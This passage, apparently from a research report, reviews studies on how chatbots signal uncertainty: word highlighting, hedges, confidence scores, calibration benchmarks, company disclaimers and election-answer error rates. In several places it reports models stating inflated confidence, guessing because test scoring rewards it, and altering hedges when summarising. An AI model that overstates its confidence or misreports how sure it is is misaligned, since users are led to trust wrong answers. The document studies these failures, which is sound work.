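But the likely-edit display was close to an answer key, because people had already found the errors in the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could train a general version on records of how programmers edit a model's suggestions. That version would learn only from mistakes that people notice, and it would also colour code that people change as a matter of taste, such as a variable name.

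Highlights also cannot mark missing code. Removing the extra "0" from the base 7 program was enough to pass the tests but left one special case unhandled. Three of the nine people who saw the likely-edit highlights on this program submitted it that way, about the same proportion as with token-probability highlights and slightly more than with plain code. They submitted it faster than the others who made the mistake, which may mean that they relied on the highlight to tell them when they were done, but with so few people this is weak evidence.

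*HiLDe* (2025) describes a coding tool that tries to make highlights on low-probability tokens more informative. When a programmer selects a highlighted token, the tool shows the model's alternatives, with explanations. This addresses the problem of tokens that have low probability only because there were several good choices, since a programmer who sees three good variable names knows there is nothing to fix. But Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants mostly disliked a mock-up that suggested alternative tokens, because they could fix a single token faster by typing. They preferred suggestions for whole lines or blocks.

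### Colours on medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested word colours on ordinary prose, which is closer to what most chatbot users read. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none working in medicine, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. Participants saw answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search Google before deciding.

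One group saw plain answers. A second saw words shaded by token probability, and could point at a word to see its exact score or move a slider to choose how uncertain a word had to be before it was highlighted. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer. The scores for the third and fourth groups weren't token probabilities, because the researchers got them by asking the model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a more detailed display from the effect of a different kind of score.

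| | Plain answer | Coloured words | Score for each step | One score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

These estimates come from the paper's text, and a table in the paper gives slightly different ones. The two differ most on agreement with wrong answers. When words are coloured, it rises by about 11 points in the table, from 47.2% to 58.3%, but by about six points in the text.

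Word colours, which were supposed to make people careful, significantly raised agreement with the model, while the other displays didn't. The colours made people more willing to accept the answer whether or not it was right, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Whether this would hurt users depends on how accurate the model is. If people followed right and wrong answers at the rates in the experiment, word colours would raise their accuracy by four to five percentage points with a model that is right 90% of the time, on either set of estimates. The gain would come only from people agreeing more often with a good model. A company could get the same effect by telling users truthfully how accurate the model is, without suggesting that the colours mark errors.

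### Scores for steps and for whole answers

By contrast, people who saw the diagram with a score for each step followed a link on about 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw plain answers. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. Both differences are statistically significant. The paper gives more than one estimate of how often the diagram group followed links, so the direction of that difference is more certain than its size.

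Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". Still, the diagram group answered as many questions correctly as the plain-text group, so that group's extra searching doesn't seem to have helped much. The researchers had chosen questions that a search engine can't easily answer. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A display that discourages searching could do more harm on questions that are easy to look up.

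The single score for the whole answer contained some useful information. It showed uncertainties of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87% on the four questions the model got wrong, and 7%, 21% and 52% on three that it got right. Someone who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%. The group that saw the scores averaged 61.7% over all eight questions. With so few questions, this rule may have worked by luck, but people clearly didn't use the scores as well as they could have.

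Perhaps participants didn't know how to read the uncertainty scores. Taken literally, an uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question means that the opposite answer is probably right. But the same screen showed several sources and two fluent paragraphs arguing for the answer. Some participants complained that they couldn't tell how the tool had arrived at its scores. People who saw the single score or the diagram became less confident in their own answers, by 0.16 and 0.29 points respectively on a five-point scale, but no more accurate.

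### Accurate colours

The results for cars and code suggest that colours help when they fall on the error. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, using a more accurate signal than token probability. They used GPT-5 to write answers about an invented company's documents, and planted false or unsupported claims in many of the answers. GPT-5 then compared each sentence with the documents and flagged any that the documents contradicted or didn't support. It flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the other 501.

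Twelve people answered quiz questions using these answers, and could also open the documents. They got 78.1% right with plain text, 84.4% when one colour marked the suspect sentences, and 87.5% when different colours separated contradictions from unsupported claims. Adding a written explanation of each warning didn't help further (86.9%), though people ranked the richer displays as more useful. In a smaller follow-up test with some of the labels deliberately switched, accuracy was lower.

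About 85% of the sentences that GPT-5 flagged were bad, so a reader had good reason to look at them. That accuracy is much easier to achieve when a program can compare an answer with the documents it is about, which isn't possible for a question with no trusted source available. A company with such an accurate detector could have the model correct the flagged sentences before anyone sees them, and show colours only for those it can't fix.

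Even accurate highlights may not help experienced people much. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with different kinds of error highlights. Highlights made by people worked only modestly better than automatic ones, and their usefulness depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. A professional translator who reads every sentence may find most errors without help, while someone skimming a chatbot's answer might not.

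### What people infer from a plain word

Highlighting some words also affects how people read the rest. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, several programmers assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. One explained, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Spell-checkers have taught people to read text this way. That is mostly safe for spelling, because words can be checked against a dictionary, but token probabilities don't establish whether a claim is true.

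This may be why word colours raised agreement in the medical experiment. A model usually gives high probabilities to most words in a fluent paragraph, even when the paragraph is wrong, so readers may have seen few coloured words and felt reassured. Villavicencio and colleagues offer a similar explanation but didn't test it directly. An experiment could test it by comparing answers with few coloured words to answers with many.

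Green highlights might reassure people even more, because they mark a figure as high-confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which one chatbot user took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Other users thought a percentage showed how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. In the car experiment, red and green highlights together worked about as well as red alone, but the green figures were almost always right.

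The experiments probably also conflict partly because some errors were harder to check than others. Someone who saw a red cargo measurement could ask about it again in a few seconds, while someone who saw a red word in a paragraph about drug approvals had to work out which claim it affected and then find a source to settle it. Bo and colleagues' participants couldn't look anything up, and highlights made them no better at telling good advice from bad.

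A display could avoid some of these problems by colouring only names, dates and figures. These details have few synonyms, so a low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact, and people can often look them up. But errors with high probabilities would still be unmarked, and none of these experiments compared this approach with colouring every word of the same answers.

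## Do confidence scores and hedged wording work better?

Instead of colouring single words, a chatbot can signal its confidence in a whole answer, with either a percentage or a hedge.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A well-calibrated chatbot that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence should get about 80 of them right. The table shows three invented chatbots that answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right.

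| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat scores | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| True scores | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Inflated scores | 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 90% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The flat scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help users choose between answers because every answer has the same score, which is just the chatbot's overall accuracy. The inflated scores are badly calibrated, but the answers with higher scores are better.

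Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The flat scores have an AUC of 0.5. The true and inflated scores both have an AUC of 0.79 because they rank the answers in the same order.

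Suppose a user working alone would get half of any group of these questions right. With the true scores, she can see that her own answer is more likely to be right than one marked 40%. If she rejects those 40 answers and uses her own, she gets 20 of those questions right instead of 16, which raises her total from 70 to 74. With the inflated scores, even the worst answers are marked 90%, so she accepts every answer unless she has learned that 90% is a low score for this chatbot.

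### Scores and better decisions

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people match their trust to its accuracy, but didn't clearly improve the decisions that people and the AI reached together. They argued that people can correct an AI only if they know something it doesn't.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found the same limit with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence by the token probabilities of the letters A to D. Letters have no synonyms, so this avoids one of the main problems with colouring words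 by token probability. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

| AUC | Model's internal confidence | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of this information reached the people who read the explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

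In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three lengths. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations (about 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 with a bare sentence of about nine words. If two chatbots were equally accurate, the wordier one would therefore probably seem more reliable.

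Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. For all three models, people's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This analysis simulates a chatbot that always matches its wording to its confidence, which nobody in the study used. Estimates might improve more with a real one, because users could learn the pattern.

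Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Overall, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to improve on them.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

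An answer that expresses uncertainty is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong.

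One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
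|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, from 1 to 5 | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence in the AI, and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same direction, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. The people without AI were still the most accurate. They also took 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 for people who saw plain answers. About 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw plain answers.

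An exploratory analysis compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. The first-person group seems to have done better partly because they were more careful even with unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw only unhedged answers. "I'm not sure" may make people think less of the system, while "It's not clear" may suggest that the question is hard. Participants' comments fit this, since 20.7% of the first-person group and 7.4% of the impersonal group attributed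 the hedges to the system's own limits.

Impersonal and first-person hedges both lowered people's accuracy a little when the AI was right and raised it more when the AI was wrong. On these figures, an impersonal hedge helps only if fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right, and a first-person hedge only if fewer than about 74% are. These thresholds apply only to the hedged answers, so even a very accurate chatbot could help people by hedging on its least reliable answers.

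Hedges also led people to check some answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web on 34.1% of questions with a hedge and 23.0% of questions without one. Most participants who explained the hedges thought the system had failed to find a clear answer. A few thought it was avoiding blame or following a ban on medical advice, and people who believe this have little reason to treat a hedged answer differently from any other.

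### Plain statements sound certain

Chatbots mostly answer without saying how confident they are, and people seem to read this as certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on about 10% of the hedged replies, but on nearly 90% of both the emphatic replies and plain ones such as "The answer is".

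New groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds with complete replies and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half the answers were wrong.

When the AI was emphatic only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, people quickly learned to use its wording to decide which answers to rely on. At first they relied on 94% of emphatic answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and about 1% of hedged ones.

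For another group, five of the answers in the first 20 rounds were emphatic and wrong. In those rounds, people relied on 81% of the emphatic answers, although only 66% were right. They chose well 76% of the time, a share that rose to only 86% in the later rounds, when the AI's wording was accurate again. They also began to misread the hedges. Every hedged answer was wrong, but they relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the first experiment's setting.

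A third group saw five correct but hedged answers. They chose well only 66% of the time in the early rounds but recovered to 98%. Unjustified hedges seem to do less lasting damage than unjustified certainty.

These groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out people who weren't trying. More importantly, participants found out at once whether they had chosen well, which chatbot users often don't. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment got no feedback, and they were no better at judging the advice after 40 questions. People would therefore probably need at least 20 rounds to learn what a chatbot's wording means.

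### Other languages and vague words

Speakers of different languages hedge to different degrees. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the test of opening words with 45 bilingual people per language. Each person saw half of the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it answered emphatically, using a large set of exam questions.

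| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both multiplied together | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates how often a person would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o's reply is emphatic. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model, gives 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. People relied on emphatic English replies much less here than in the 2024 experiment, so the exact rates depend on who takes part and which phrases they see.

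GPT-4o followed local habits and hedged far more in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of its expressions of confidence. The extra hedging didn't protect Japanese readers, who were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. If hedging is the normal way to speak, a hedge warns readers less, so wording that a company tests in English could fail to have the intended effect once translated.

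Even within English, people interpret hedges differently. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 94 people turned 14 phrases, such as "likely" and "almost certain", into percentages. As a group, they ranked the phrases consistently, but individuals gave quite different numbers for the same phrase. Giving a number avoids this problem, but many people find probabilities hard to interpret.

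A model can also change the hedges in text it summarizes. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, both reporting that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism, which is a false claim. Both changes moved the headline towards the truth, but either would mislead a reader about how sure the scientists were.

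### How honest are the scores of current models?

A company can produce a confidence score by calculating it from token probabilities, measuring how often repeated attempts give the same answer, or asking the model for a number. Asking works with any model, so researchers have tested it most widely.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 four-option questions and state their confidence. Some questions were impossible to work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses every time and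 honestly states 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, so users of a company's cheaper model probably get less reliable confidence scores. Part of this difference arises because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as honest confidence.

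Some strong models are still clearly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. A user who took the scores literally would expect about two wrong answers in 100 and get about 18. The scores also barely varied. When the evidence for the answers was buried, 118 answers had a stated confidence of 90% to 100%, and only five had 60% to 89%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

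Newer models' verdicts seem to fit their stated confidence better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this by comparing older and newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on tasks where the model judges another text. A better fit doesn't show that the confidence is justified, since a model could consistently state 98% and be wrong 18% of the time.

Calibration can be far worse on very hard problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 were left. The model solved nine, with computer-checked proofs, far fewer than the 54 its own estimates implied.

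| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's confidence scores were nearly useless as probabilities but useful for ranking problems, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the highest-scoring problems. The AUC is a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems, some of them closely related. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed, which may be harder than judging an answer it has already written.

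### Why models sound sure

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident errors partly to how developers test models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of getting a birthday right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

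"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The model was told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then scores, on average:

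p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 60% confidence then loses three points on average by answering, while one with 95% confidence gains half a point. The best strategy is therefore to answer when confidence is above the threshold and express uncertainty otherwise.

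OpenAI's web page on the same argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

| | Gave no answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A ranking by accuracy puts the older o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. These figures support the complaint about scoreboards, but they also show that a company can cut guessing sharply before the scoreboards change. Some test organisers already collect the information they would need to change their rankings. Scale AI, for example, measures calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but ranks models by accuracy.

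Training on human ratings probably also discourages hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined a publicly available reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. On average it scored plain answers 4.03, emphatic answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. It penalised hedging heavily even though, in the human ratings it learned from, hedges were only slightly more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Raters did not particularly prefer emphatic language, so this training mainly favours plain statements, which readers take as a sign of certainty.

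Steyvers and colleagues suggest two further reasons why a model with useful internal confidence might still write overconfident explanations. First, raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, which sound convincing. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it. Their experiments provide no direct evidence for either reason.

### Do users want to hear doubt?

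Hedging can put people off using a system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated their wish to use the system 3.25 out of 5 with plain answers and 2.91 with first-person hedges, a significant drop. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and said they couldn't trust it. Yet accuracy was about nine percentage points higher among people who saw first-person hedges. Users notice an irritating hedge immediately but may never learn of the mistake it prevented, so a company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could easily remove a hedge that works.

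The wish to use the system was 3.36 among people who saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear", about the same as among people who saw plain answers. Each hedge still lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by about 14 points. Impersonal hedges might therefore be a reasonable compromise, but their overall gain in accuracy over plain answers was small enough to be due to chance.

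The system in this experiment also hedged on half of its answers, which would annoy most users. A good chatbot would have to hedge much less often for the hedges to be useful. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that gets five of every 100 answers wrong and hedges on ten, which include half of the errors. About 75% of those ten answers would be right, and based on Kim and colleagues' figures, hedging on them would slightly lower users' accuracy. If the chatbot hedged on only four answers, two of them wrong, the hedges would help, and users would see one in every 25 answers.

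This requires scores that pick out the worst few answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence could hardly do that, because nearly all its scores were above 90%.

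## What do companies tell users now, and what does the law require?

Few of the measures researchers have tested appear in the chatbots people use every day. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all show a general disclaimer on the chat screen. Their makers put almost all other information on pages that users have to look for.

### What people see without looking for it

| Product | Disclaimer on the chat screen | Source links |
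|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | With answers that use web search |
| Claude | "Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." | With answers that use web search |
| Gemini | "Gemini is AI and can make mistakes" | On some answers, behind a Sources button or in the text |
| Copilot | A reminder that Copilot can make mistakes | Below answers based on web results |

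The notices are short and easy to overlook. In 500 Yojanas' *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, a blogger who builds websites with Gemini describes its notice as "tiny" and at the very bottom of the screen. The wording also varies, and BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes a version that tells users to double-check Gemini. Copilot adds regular reminders that AI is not human, according to Microsoft's (2026) Transparency Note for personal accounts.

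Source links are the only common feature that differs from answer to answer. ChatGPT can search the web by default, so people may get links without asking for them. Gemini doesn't always provide links, and Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that if there is no Sources button, Gemini gave none for that response.

The companies' help pages don't describe any score for the chatbot's confidence in a particular answer. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude can state wrong information confidently without any signal that it needs checking, and that turning on web search doesn't reliably fix this. Claude's footer does include advice to double-check, but the advice is the same for every answer.

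### What the companies explain elsewhere

The help pages are more useful than the footers. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including wrong dates, invented quotations and references to nonexistent sources. It warns that ChatGPT may sound sure when it is wrong, recommends using it as "a first draft, not a final source", and tells people to open the links when accuracy matters. These details could help someone decide which answers to check.

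OpenAI gives even more practical advice in *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*. It explains that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very specific or complex, or when the answer depends on recent events. It also warns that ChatGPT can misread the sources it cites or mix up details from several of them. However, the guide reaches only the families who open it.

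In its shorter help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic attributes errors partly to out-of-date training data and mentions quotations that look authoritative but have no basis. It advises people to scrutinise high-stakes advice and read the websites Claude cites, which may contain context that Claude left out.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published explanations of next-word prediction. An older version of Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ*, from 2025, described how a model completes "Harry [blank]" with a probable word such as "Styles" or "Potter". Microsoft's Transparency Note defines language models as models trained on text to predict words in sequences. OpenAI's explanation is in its privacy policy, where few people would look to find out how a chatbot works. According to the version captured in March 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website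 that tracks companies' terms, ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, which may not be the most accurate ones.

Chatbots are unreliable sources on how they themselves work. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, for instance when asked how it was trained or how it cites sources. In its older FAQ, Google also says that Gemini sometimes falsely claimed to have been trained on people's Gmail messages.

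Companies also publish system cards, long technical reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. They contain far more numbers than the help pages, but the companies write them mainly for researchers, journalists and officials. Someone asking about a tax deadline is unlikely to open one, and a trivia test score wouldn't help them much in judging whether the model is right about tax deadlines.

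Microsoft's Transparency Note is long too, but it contains no accuracy figure. Microsoft argues that two people may disagree about how useful the same answer is, so it defines good performance broadly as Copilot performing "as users expect". That definition makes some sense for poems and presentations but is a poor one for factual questions, because a wrong answer can be what the user expected. The note does include one comparison that could help people decide when to check an answer: Copilot worked best in English at release.

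### How the warnings have changed

ChatGPT's first users had to click past start-up screens before they could use it. Screenshots in an appendix called *ChatGPT Disclaimers* show that these screens described ChatGPT as a free research preview, warned that it might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and said it was not intended to give advice.

By May 2023, every page of ChatGPT had a permanent line, which Willison (2023) quotes in full in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The current line drops the list of topics and adds an instruction to check. Nearly every factual question is about people, places or facts, so the list did little to identify ChatGPT's weak points, and the change probably made little difference to anyone deciding what to check.

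Warnings inside the answers have changed more. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that people had typed into search engines and symptom checkers, asking each question three times. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

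| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put a disclaimer on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included one in 2.5%.

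Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models they tested on images, added a disclaimer to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms and 68.8% of those about chest X-rays. A simple average of the four models' rates would be about 10%, which is still a large fall from 2023 but a smaller one than they report.

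The decline may have been less severe for users than it looks in the study, for two reasons. The researchers reached the models through developers' interfaces, which don't show the footers that people see in the apps. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than "I am an AI". A later audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), counted both disclaimers and advice to see a professional in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of answers and stated that they weren't qualified to give medical recommendations in 11%.

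The models in *Curbside Chatbots* recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Disclaimers appeared in 11% of answers on average, but Qwen 3.5 Plus, a Chinese model, included one in 91% of its answers. The audit found no clear pattern across generations of models, so the steady decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues observed may have stopped, or may not have applied to questions like these.

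Sharma and colleagues see the decline as a danger and want disclaimers on every medical answer. On images, models with fewer disclaimers tended to be more accurate (r = −0.64), but the researchers worry that people will overestimate accurate models too. A sentence repeated on every medical answer would have the same weakness as the footer. Their other proposal, that disclaimers should vary with the seriousness of the case, is better.

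Gemini once had a button under each answer that helped users check it by searching the web for its claims. According to Google's 2024 help page, a green highlight meant that Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and an orange one meant that it had found content likely to differ. The feature skipped code and tables.

The colours in Google's double-check feature came from a comparison with other documents, not from token probabilities. Google warned in its older FAQ that the feature might mark a statement as matching a web page that contradicted it, and that the page itself might be wrong. Google's current help page on sources describes only the Sources button and doesn't mention the double-check feature, though that doesn't prove that Google withdrew it.

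### One warning, very different error rates

A footer tells people little about a chatbot's accuracy on a particular subject, such as the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US public radio network NPR, describes tests of seven chatbots by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

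Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

All three products have footers saying that they can make mistakes, so a voter who read them would have had no reason to check Claude more carefully than ChatGPT. But Claude's higher error rate justifies spending more time on checking. For a voter who would spend up to ten minutes to get a right answer, checking ChatGPT's answer is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute, while the limit for Claude's is about three minutes and 20 seconds, which is enough time to find the state's election website.

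Other tests that autumn show how hard it would be to show users a single error rate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 12% were inaccurate or outdated and could have misled someone in a way that affected their ability to vote, which is close to NPR's 14%. In two answers, Meta's model Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

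CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, covered a study in which two models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in current primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website. A company could truthfully advertise an error rate near zero or a very high one, depending on the test date and whether omissions count as errors.

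OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers voting questions in the United States. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes taking deadlines, polling places and registration rules from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles them with state and local officials. The answers also link to official sources. This improves the answers and makes them quicker to check, without relying on people to notice a warning. But it requires someone to maintain a reliable database, which is feasible for polling places and much less so for most of what people ask.

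### What the law requires

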